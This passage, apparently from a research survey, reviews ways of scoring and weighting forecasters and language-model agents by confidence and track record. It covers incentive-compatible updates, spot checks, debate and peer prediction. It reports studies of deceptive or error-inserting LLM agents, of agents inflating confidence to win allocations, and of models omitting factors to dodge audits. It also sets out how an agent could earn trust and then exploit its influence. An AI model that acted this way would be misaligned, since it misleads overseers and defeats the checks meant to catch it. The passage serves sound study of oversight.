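An agent minimises its expected Brier penalty by reporting its true beliefs. But its influence depends on its share of the total weight, which also depends on how the other agents score. Freeman and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes raise its expected share by misreporting, even under a proper scoring rule.

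That example uses a close relative of Hedge, but in Hedge itself an agent can also gain weight by misreporting its belief. Suppose three agents start with equal weight. Two say that an event has no chance of happening, and the third believes the chance is 50%. With a learning rate of 1, the third agent's expected share of the weight is 39.72% if it honestly reports 50%, and 39.80% if it reports 56%. If the event happens, its rivals lose most of their weight, so a better score raises its share more in that case than if the event doesn't happen. The agent therefore gains by shifting its report towards the outcome on which its rivals would score badly.

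That gain is tiny, but a contest with a single prize can distort reports much more. Suppose ten agents each believe that an answer is 60% likely to be right, and the one with the best score on that question takes all the influence. If they all say 60%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning. An agent that says 100% while the others still say 60% wins 60% of the time. Leaderboards can create the same incentive. Freeman and colleagues point out that the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title "Superforecaster" and perks such as paid conference travel.

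In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) studied agents that care about their raw weight rather than their share of the total weight. With the Brier score, the judge can easily make honesty the best strategy for these agents by multiplying each weight by 1 − η × loss. Honesty is harder to secure with other measures of loss, such as the absolute loss |c − y|. Under that loss, an agent that is right 60% of the time expects to lose 0.48 by saying 60% but only 0.40 by saying 100%. They proved that, with selfish agents and this loss, no algorithm can guarantee that regret per question shrinks to zero.

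For agents that care about their share, Freeman and colleagues propose the Weighted-Score Update:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)]

The shares always add up to 1, so the judge never has to rescale them. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) identifies that rescaling as the source of the distortion in the standard method. With this method, an agent's expected share falls linearly as its expected loss rises, so the agent does best to minimise its expected loss, which means being honest. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) also uses only linear updates, for settings where the judge consults one agent per question.

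The rule that encourages honest reporting has a weaker accuracy guarantee than Hedge. Its regret bound is 2√(T × ln K), about 2.8 times Hedge's. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from people who had predicted all 267 games of a season. It did about as well as the standard method that multiplies weights by 1 − η × loss, and Hedge did better than both. But the forecasts had already been recorded, so nobody could change their reports in response to the rule.

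An agent that cares about its influence in later rounds can still gain slightly by misreporting under the Weighted-Score Update. Freeman and colleagues therefore suggest a lottery. For each past question, the judge draws one winner at random, with better odds for more accurate agents. The judge then follows the agent with the most wins. Agents that plan ahead do best by reporting honestly under the lottery, but it did worse than the Weighted-Score Update on the football forecasts, especially with many forecasters.

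Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, turned this idea into the first method proven both to keep agents honest when they plan ahead and to make regret per question shrink to zero. Its regret bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents, much faster than Hedge's. The proof of honesty assumes that each agent regards the questions as unrelated, so it doesn't cover an agent that expects one mistaken idea to affect many answers.

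### Scoring human experts

Risk analysts have weighted experts by their accuracy for decades. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, from 1991, experts first answer about ten extra questions from their own field, and the analyst compares their answers with the true values (Cooke and Colson, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, 2015). For each quantity, an expert gives a range, usually by naming values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

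The analyst multiplies two scores to get an expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the expert's ranges fit the true values. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth for nine quantities out of ten scores well. If they contain it for only five, the score is close to zero, because an expert with accurate ranges would do that badly less than 0.2% of the time. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ones. In the long run, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe, but ten questions are too few to guarantee this.

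Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the classical model, from 2006 to March 2015, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning their ranges fitted the true values acceptably well. Overall, combinations weighted by performance were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. The method takes work because someone has to find suitable test questions for every field. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

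Another approach is to measure how much each person improves the group's forecasts. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) define a forecaster's contribution as the average difference between the crowd's score with and without that person. Suppose four people give an event a 40% chance, a fifth gives it 80%, and it happens. The crowd's average is 48% with the fifth person and 40% without, so including that person cuts the crowd's Brier penalty from 0.36 to 0.27. Each of the other four makes it slightly worse. If all five had said 80%, each person's contribution would have been zero.

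Budescu and Chen tested this on 1,233 volunteers who forecast 104 current events. They predicted each event using weights set from the other 103. The table shows their scores converted to Brier penalties.

| How the forecasts were combined | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all 1,233 people | 0.164 |
| Plain average of the 420 who forecast at least ten events | 0.163 |
| Those 420, weighted by past scores | 0.227 |
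| The best 220 by past score, weighted by past scores | 0.199 |
| Plain average of the 220 with positive contributions | 0.135 |
| Those 220, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |

Weighting people by their contribution cut the penalty by 28% compared with the plain average of all 420 people, and most of that gain came from leaving out those who made the crowd worse. Budescu and Chen argue that past scores are a poor way to tell people apart, because nearly everyone does well on some events and badly on others. That could explain why weights based on past scores didn't help, but not why they made the forecasts so much worse.

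Past scores were more useful in the Good Judgment Project. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues compared the methods in four groups of forecasters in each of two years. Weighting by past scores beat the plain average in seven of the eight comparisons, and weighting by contribution beat both in all eight. The advantage of contribution weighting over the plain average was 48% to 64% in the first year and 10% to 38% in the second.

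Contribution weights reward exaggeration if agents know about them. Suppose four people put the chance of an event at 50% and a fifth believes it is 70%. The fifth person maximises their expected contribution by bringing the crowd's average as close as possible to 70%. Their best report is therefore 100%, which raises the average only to 60%. The volunteers in the first study had no such incentive, since their public leaderboard ranked them on participation and accuracy.

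### Track records for language models

Researchers have built similar systems for groups of language models. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at 0.5. After each question, the team receives a reward between −1 and 1 for its final answer, and each agent's score changes according to its contribution:

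new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

When agents answer separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution by comparing the team's reward with and without that agent. When they talk before answering, a model judge estimates their contributions from the discussion. The agents never see these numbers, so they can't optimize for them.

In the main experiments, two agents tried to answer correctly and three inserted subtle errors. All five used the same small model, and another copy of that model combined their answers. On school mathematics, telling the combining copy each agent's credibility raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B when agents exchanged messages at random. For Llama 3.2 with agents in a chain, accuracy rose from 23% to 43%. But a plain majority vote did even better on the mathematics questions, partly because the agents assigned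 to insert errors sometimes switched to the right answer.

The system depends heavily on its judge. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the accuracy of the Qwen agents on school mathematics fell by 54%. On programming problems, GPT-4o mini often approved faulty code even though it had a reference solution and tests. In another example of misjudgment, an agent that ended with the correct answer lost credibility because the team's answer was wrong and the judge had given that agent the largest share of the responsibility.

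R²-MAD looks up how an agent did in similar debates instead of keeping one running score. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, store the agents' answers from past debates, along with whether each was right. In a new debate, each agent retrieves several similar cases and estimates the reliability of each peer:

estimated reliability = (total similarity of cases where the peer was right) / (total similarity of all retrieved cases)

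Each similarity score compares the peer's current response with one of its past responses. If the five retrieved cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the peer was right in the first, second and fourth, its estimated reliability is 2.2/3.0, or 73%. The prompt labels a peer "high confidence" above 55% and "low confidence" below 45%. The retrieval rule favours debates in which the retrieving agent itself was right, so this estimate can differ from the peer's overall accuracy.

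Jin and colleagues tested groups of three agents on mathematics, economics, engineering and common misconceptions. The table shows average accuracy. "Repeated sampling" takes the most common of many answers from one agent. In "labels only", agents see the reliability labels but not the retrieved cases.

| Model | Repeated sampling | Ordinary debate | Labels only | Retrieved cases only | Full R²-MAD |
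|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 49.0% | 50.5% |

The reliability labels alone added at most about one percentage point to ordinary debate. Adding them to the retrieved cases gained 1.2 to 2.2 points over the cases alone. The benefits were larger on questions where most agents started out wrong. On those questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in economics was 29.4% with R²-MAD and 17.7% with ordinary debate. In engineering, the labels reduced harmful revision from 41.0% to 25.5%. The groups still got most of these questions wrong.

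*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a committee of models to grade nine language models' answers and attach an uncertainty to each grade. It averages the grades into a table showing how well each model has done in each subject. Another model then reads this table along with the nine models' new answers and writes a combined answer.

On science questions across nine subjects, Roundtable Policy's combined answers scored 13.0% higher than a typical single model, and in eight of the subjects they beat the best single model by 1.4 to 6.2 points. A plain vote improved on a typical model by 5.0%, and a confidence-weighted vote by only 3.7%. Mixture-of-Agents, which also writes combined answers but keeps no record of past accuracy, gained 13.4%, although it used almost three times as many tokens as Roundtable Policy. Much of Roundtable Policy's advantage over voting may therefore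 come from writing a new answer.

The record did affect the result, however. With only one past round in the table, the combined answers were worse than those of a typical single model, evidently because so short a record misled the combining model. The answers kept improving as the researchers added more rounds.

These systems differ in how much they depend on true answers.

| Method | What it learns from | Source of the verdicts |
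|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Brier penalty for each forecast | True answers |
| Cooke's method | Ranges given for test questions | True answers |
| Contribution weighting | Change in the crowd's score | True answers |
| Credibility scoring | Each agent's part in the team's result | True answers or a model judge |
| R²-MAD | Right and wrong answers in similar debates | True answers in the tests; a checking model or running code could replace them |
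| Roundtable Policy | Average grades in each subject | Model graders, with reference answers for science questions but not for research proposals |

Grades are less dependable without reference answers. Yao and colleagues measured how similarly their graders ranked the answers, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was 0.64 to 0.72 on science questions but only 0.15 to 0.26 on research proposals.

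The three systems for language models also ignore the agents' stated confidence and use a measured record instead. This protects the systems from agents that overstate their confidence, but an agent that knows which of its answers are doubtful cannot report it. Correcting stated confidence instead of ignoring it keeps that information.

### Where track records fail

A new agent has no record, and any starting weight has a drawback. In the Hedge example, the overclaiming agent had only 6% of the weight after 20 questions. If newcomers get an equal share, it could return under another name and have 50% again. Giving newcomers little weight prevents this, but good agents then take longer to gain influence. If the better agent in that example had joined with 1% of the weight, it would have needed about 34 questions to catch up. Testing agents in advance, as Cooke does, avoids the delay. Language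 models can answer hundreds of test questions in minutes, but the results are reliable only if the models haven't seen the questions in training.

A short record is an unreliable measure of an agent's accuracy. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a 37% chance of getting five or fewer of ten questions right. After 20 claims, an observed accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 80%. Hedge's weights are also noisy. If the two agents in the example err independently, there is about an 8% chance that the overclaiming agent will still have the greater weight after 20 questions.

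Mild overclaiming is even harder to detect. An agent that says 80% and is right 70% of the time loses only 0.01 more per question than an equally accurate agent that says 70%. At a learning rate of 1, its weight takes about 230 questions to fall to a tenth of the other agent's.

A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. Budescu and Chen also studied professional forecasters in a European Central Bank survey of inflation and economic growth. Only 27% improved the group's forecasts of both, while 41% improved one but not the other. Keeping a separate record for each subject helps, but it makes each record shorter. A judge with 400 past answers across 20 subjects has only 20 per subject, which makes its accuracy in each one uncertain. Separate records also can't help where every agent is weak. In biology, Roundtable Policy scored below eight of its nine models, which Yao and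 colleagues attribute to the models' uncertainty and disagreement.

Question difficulty also matters because an agent can earn trust in its "95%" claims on easy questions and then make the same claim about a hard one. Hedge and contribution weighting compare agents on the same questions, so easy questions do little to affect their relative weights. But this comparison doesn't show how reliable a "95%" claim is on hard questions.

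A model update can immediately make a record obsolete, even if the model's name stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6 had a much better Brier score on ConfidenceBench than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, so using the older model's record would have given the newer one too little weight. A judge can give old results less weight, for example by multiplying past losses by 0.95 after each question. The record then behaves roughly like one based on only the last 20 questions, so it adapts quickly but is again very noisy. R²-MAD doesn't adapt during use because its memory stays fixed once testing begins, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may become less useful as tasks change.

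The most serious weakness is that an agent can behave well until it has enough influence to do harm. Suppose an agent says 95% and is right 95% of the time for 50 questions, while its rival says 65% and is right 65% of the time. The first agent loses 0.18 less per question, so at a learning rate of 1 it ends up with about 8,000 times the rival's weight. If it then starts giving confident wrong answers, it loses 0.675 more per question than its rival. It still keeps the greater weight for about 14 questions, because each wrong answer cancels the lead gained from about four honest ones. A lower learning rate doesn't shorten this period, because it slows the rise and the fall equally.

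Capping an agent's influence limits the damage. If the rival always keeps at least 1% of the weight, the dishonest agent stays ahead for about seven questions instead of 14. But if one question matters far more than the rest, a single false answer to it may still do serious damage. Hedge's guarantee counts every question equally, so it doesn't protect against this unless the judge assigns larger losses to important questions. Even then, the judge applies the loss only after acting on the answer.

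People are vulnerable to the same tactic. Jones and colleagues found that participants accepted a wrong answer from an assistant that had previously been reliable. Ebrahimi and colleagues' adversaries were easier to catch because they had instructions to mislead the team from the start, and the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated adversaries could evade credibility scoring.

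## What can check confidence when the true answer stays unknown?

An agent builds a track record only when somebody learns the true answers. But people most need advice on questions they can't settle themselves, such as whether a large program contains a flaw or whether a new drug will cause harm in twenty years. They learn some of those answers too late to affect the decision and never learn others. A record on checkable questions is a weak substitute, because an agent can be reliable on those and overconfident on the rest.

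### Spot checks

Suppose it takes an expert a week to check one answer, so the judge can afford to check only 5% of them. If the judge picks those answers at random and multiplies each penalty by 20, the agent's expected penalty is the same as under full checking. For any share r of checked answers,

expected penalty = r × (penalty / r) + (1 − r) × 0 = penalty

The Brier score therefore still favours honesty, however few answers the judge checks.

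Checking only 5% of answers makes the penalty noisy. If an agent is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence, its penalty is 3.2 for a checked answer that is right, 7.2 for a checked answer that is wrong, and zero for the 95% of answers that go unchecked. The variance of its penalty is 134 times as high as under full checking. Over 20 questions, the judge has a 36% chance of checking no answers.

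Multiplying the penalties also adds no information about the agent. With full checking, the extra penalty for saying 90% instead of 60% typically exceeds zero by two standard deviations after about 43 questions. With 5% checking, this takes about 930 questions, or roughly 46 checks. Spot checks preserve the incentive while checking few answers, but a judge who wants to measure an agent's reliability needs about as many checks as with full checking.

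*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how noisy payments were in two simulated systems, each with six language-model agents. When each agent had a 10% chance of being checked, the variance of payments was 15 times the level under full checking for web searches and 30 times for database faults. The system checked no agents in more than half the rounds.

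The argument for honesty also assumes that agents care only about their average payoff and can bear any penalty. Limited liability caps how much an agent can lose. The table shows the expected penalty for the agent that is right 60% of the time when 5% of answers are checked.

| Maximum penalty | Says 60% | Says 90% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
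| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If penalties are limited to 10, the agent does best by claiming certainty, because the limit cuts the penalty for a confident error from 20 to 10 and leaves the penalties for honest claims unchanged. Honesty beats claiming certainty only if the maximum penalty is at least p/r, where p is the agent's true chance of being right. Here p/r is 12, compared with 0.6 under full checking. The judge can avoid the problem by giving rewards instead of penalties, but must then be able to give a reward as large as 20 for a single answer. A training procedure that clips large penalties would impose a similar limit on a language model.

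The choice of which answers to check must not depend on what the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the verifier mainly audits reported factors, a model can avoid an audit by leaving a factor out. Reserving 10% of the audits for factors picked regardless of the report made honesty more rewarding than complete silence in almost every case.

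Unchecked answers also give agents a reason to overstate their competence if they gain from claiming more. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) analyses a scheme that grades checked agents by a proper scoring rule and unchecked agents by the competence they claim. Agents report honestly under this scheme only if it checks everyone. A confidence-weighted vote has the same weakness because it gives unchecked agents more influence when they claim more confidence.

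Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of exaggeration when they gave places to the two agents with the highest stated confidence and told the models what a place was worth. Stated confidence rose by 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the agents that would have missed out raised their reports above the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff. An agent 5 points short of a place loses only 0.0025 in expected score by exaggerating enough to win it, and gains the whole value of the place.

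Deducting the value of a place from the winners' payments removes that incentive. When models could consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the deduction cut the share crossing the cutoff from 75% to 2%. But the deduction has to be accurate. In simulations where the assumed value was off by 5%, only about 15% of allocations matched those under honest reporting. With a more elaborate rule that also charges agents for displacing others, 46.5% matched.

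### Prover-estimator debate

Spot checks still need someone who can settle the sampled questions. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a person has to settle only one small part of a question.

In earlier designs, one debater breaks a claim into parts and the opponent attacks the part that looks false. A dishonest debater can make that part impossible to find. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test and learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can work out which range holds a factor, so the honest opponent has to guess which one to attack.

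The new protocol gives the opponent, called the estimator, an easier job:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover calls that probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into parts.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the parts. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim, the prover gains the difference if it called the direction correctly and loses it if it didn't. The estimator's payoff is the exact opposite.
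4. The prover picks one part, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that part.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and that judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities in the payoff.

Suppose the estimator gives 90% to a claim that is true only if both of its parts are true, then gives each part 60% and treats them as independent. Those numbers imply only 36% for the whole claim, so a prover that called 90% too high expects to gain 0.54 times the stake for that round. The estimator is therefore penalized for giving the whole claim more confidence than its estimates for the parts support.

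In the prime-number example, the estimator can rate the number as almost certainly not prime and give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Whichever range the prover picks will probably contain no factor, so the estimator's rating will be only 10 points too low. The estimator wins by expressing reasonable doubt, without finding the range that contains a factor.

The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A ten-step argument in which every step must hold has a ρ of 10.

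With d levels of splitting, the main theorem has two halves:

- An honest prover that can answer every subquestion, and has a ρ-stable way of splitting the claim, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation.

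If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest prover earns at least 0.0039, while a prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.0023 plus the margin. A second theorem covers training. If the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover is right more than 1 − 5ε of the time at equilibrium. For 95% accuracy, ε is 1%, so each of the two assumptions, stability and the prover's ability to answer every subquestion, can fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, or about 1 in 25,600 here.

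The protocol also favours arguments with few parts, because each extra part multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by more than eight. It rejects a true answer if all the arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

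The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it in practice. The estimator also only has to give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. If the estimator and the prover share a misconception, the estimator can be confidently wrong without penalty, unless the debate reaches a part that the human judge gets right.

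Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long reading passages. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. The estimator was trained on its Brier score and the prover by reinforcement learning, but neither improved reliably. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator rated nearly everything close to 50%.

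Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The prover's arguments were too incoherent to satisfy the stability assumption, and the debates were too shallow to test hidden flaws. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, but these models were so small that lack of ability could explain much of it.

### Scoring answers against other answers

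Peer prediction needs no true answers at all. It scores an agent by how much its answer helps to predict a peer's answer. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate model, called the expert, makes the predictions:

score = log(probability of the peer's answer, given the agent's answer) − log(probability of the peer's answer)

Take a yes-or-no question with even odds, and two agents who are each right 80% of the time and err independently. If both are honest, their answers match 68% of the time. An expert who knows this raises the probability of a matching answer from 50% to 68%, which gives the agent 0.31 for a match and −0.45 for a mismatch. With an honest peer, the agent's average score is

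- 0.07 if it gives its honest answer
- −0.07 if it always says "yes"
- −0.21 if it says the opposite of what it believes.

Each model therefore does best by answering honestly when the others do. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Without shared expectations, the result still holds approximately if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied.

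However, if both agents always say "yes" and the expert still expects honest answers, each scores 0.31 every time. Two honest agents with identical misconceptions also give matching answers every time, so they score the same 0.31, over four times the score of the agents with independent errors. Peer prediction can reward shared error, much as people without feedback come to trust advisers who agree with them.

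Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. Small experts were also good at telling honest models from deceptive ones over 100 times their size. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

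A weak expert helps because it can't work out the answer alone, so its prediction depends heavily on what the agent tells it. With a stronger expert, the method can fail. The correlation between scores and whether answers were right was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some of those questions.

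The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Koriat found many general-knowledge questions that most people get confidently wrong.

Deceptive majorities are also a problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method rewarded deception once half or more of the participants were deceptive. It worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In a separate test with models from three families, half of them deceptive, the method could still distinguish the honest models when it used small experts, so it measures more than similarity to the majority.

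Peer prediction scores answers, but a judge can also score stated confidence against an imperfect check. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) does this when the check's error rates are known. Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time, whatever the truth. If R is the Brier penalty for a right answer and W the penalty for a wrong one, the judge can charge

(0.8R − 0.2W)/0.6 when the checker approves the answer

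(0.8W − 0.2R)/0.6 when the checker rejects it

The checker's errors then cancel out on average, and the agent's expected penalty is R when it is right and W when it is wrong. But the correction assumes that the checker errs independently of the agent. If the checker approves everything the agent believes, the agent's penalty is −0.26 for saying 90% and −0.33 for saying 100%, so claiming certainty gives it the lowest penalty. This could easily happen if the agent and the checker are models trained on similar text.

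A judge who has a few true answers could use them for spot checks and rely on peer prediction for the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares how often a judge must spot-check to get honest reports with and without peer prediction. Its subtitle is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". One likely reason is that peer prediction rewards agreement, and the spot checks have to outweigh that reward.

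### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a different way to use other people's answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The judge chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 78 say Sydney. Those 78 predict, on average, that 90% of people will agree with them. The 22 who say Canberra know that it's a common mistake, and predict that 80% will say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is

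0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 80% = 87.8%

Sydney got 78%, less than predicted, and Canberra got 22%, more than the predicted 12.2%. This makes Canberra the surprisingly popular answer, although it would lose a plain vote and, in Koriat's model of misleading questions, a confidence-weighted vote.

The rule works if people know roughly how others would answer in each case. Suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would say Sydney if it were the capital, and 78% if it were not. Anyone who isn't certain of the answer will predict a figure between the two. If Canberra is the capital, only 78% say Sydney, which is less than they predict, so more people than predicted say Canberra. If Sydney is the capital, 95% say so, which is more than they predict. In both cases the true answer is more common than they predict, even when few people give it.

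The rule can fail if the minority underestimates how outnumbered it is. If the Sydney group predicted that 70% of people would answer Sydney and the Canberra group predicted 60%, the average prediction would be 67.8%. Sydney's actual share of 78% would exceed that, making Sydney the surprisingly popular answer.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to language models without asking them for predictions. It uses the probability that one model gives an answer when another model has given a particular answer. For each model, it averages this probability over the other models' actual answers, then adds up the averages to get the answer's expected number of votes. The method picks the answer whose actual votes exceed its expected votes by the most.

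Suppose models A and B are near-copies that say "yes", while C says "no". The models' habits are as follows:

- When A or B says "yes", the other also says "yes" 95% of the time.
- When C says "no", A and B each still say "yes" 40% of the time.
- When A or B says "yes", C says "yes" 80% of the time.

The expected number of "yes" votes is 0.675 + 0.675 + 0.80 = 2.15. Only two models said "yes", which is fewer than expected, so "no" wins. The near-copies' agreement is weak evidence because it was predictable. A judge could estimate these probabilities from past answers without knowing which were right, but would need the correct answers to test whether overruling majorities this way raises accuracy.

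Shared errors limit all these methods. The surprisingly popular rule can select a correct minority answer, but only if at least one model gives it. If every model's answer for the capital of Australia is Sydney, the answers contain no evidence for Canberra.

### Private answers, neutral wording and logs

Collecting each agent's answer privately before discussion takes little extra work and has the strongest evidence behind it. It prevents the first confident speaker from starting a cascade and preserves answers that no other agent has influenced. Pitre and colleagues found that stated confidence was more informative before discussion than after, and Elahi and colleagues got most of their method's benefit from first answers alone. Asking again privately after discussion can reveal hidden dissent, since many agents in Huang and colleagues' study still held the right answer but didn't defend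 it in public. Collecting answers privately doesn't remove errors that the models learned in training.

Removing confidence wording before the judge reads an answer would stop judges from penalising hedges, but it would also remove any information the hedges carry. In EMBER, Llama-3-8B picked the right response 94.1% of the time if only the wrong one was hedged, 46.8% if only the right one was, and 77.0% if neither was. If h is the share of pairs in which the hedged response is the wrong one, neutral wording helps when

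94.1h + 46.8(1 − h) < 77.0

This holds when h, the share of a speaker's hedges that fall on the wrong answer, is below 64%. For GPT-4o, the threshold is 63%, although there was much less to gain. Above the threshold, the judge is better off seeing the hedges. A judge could also read every answer in the same plain style with a calibrated confidence figure beside it, but calibrating that figure requires questions with known answers.

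A log of belief changes would show whether an agent changed its mind because of evidence or pressure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose recording each belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and how open it is to manipulation. Their proposed filter would block large changes backed by little evidence and discount agreement among agents that may not be independent, such as several accounts under one person's control.

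In a prototype test on 1,013 attempts at deception using text and images, the filter cut the share of unsafe responses from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks on agents' tools and memory, the filter cut the share that got through from 6.5% to zero. These tests measured resistance to manipulation, not whether agents give more accurate answers after a discussion when their changes go through the filter.

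A log is also only as reliable as the reasons agents record in it. Hao and colleagues found that models often change their answers when they reconsider alone, so an agent that credits a peer's argument might have changed its answer anyway. The judge can test a random sample of log entries by asking each agent to reconsider the same question without the peer's message. If answers change just as often without it, the logged reasons probably weren't the cause.
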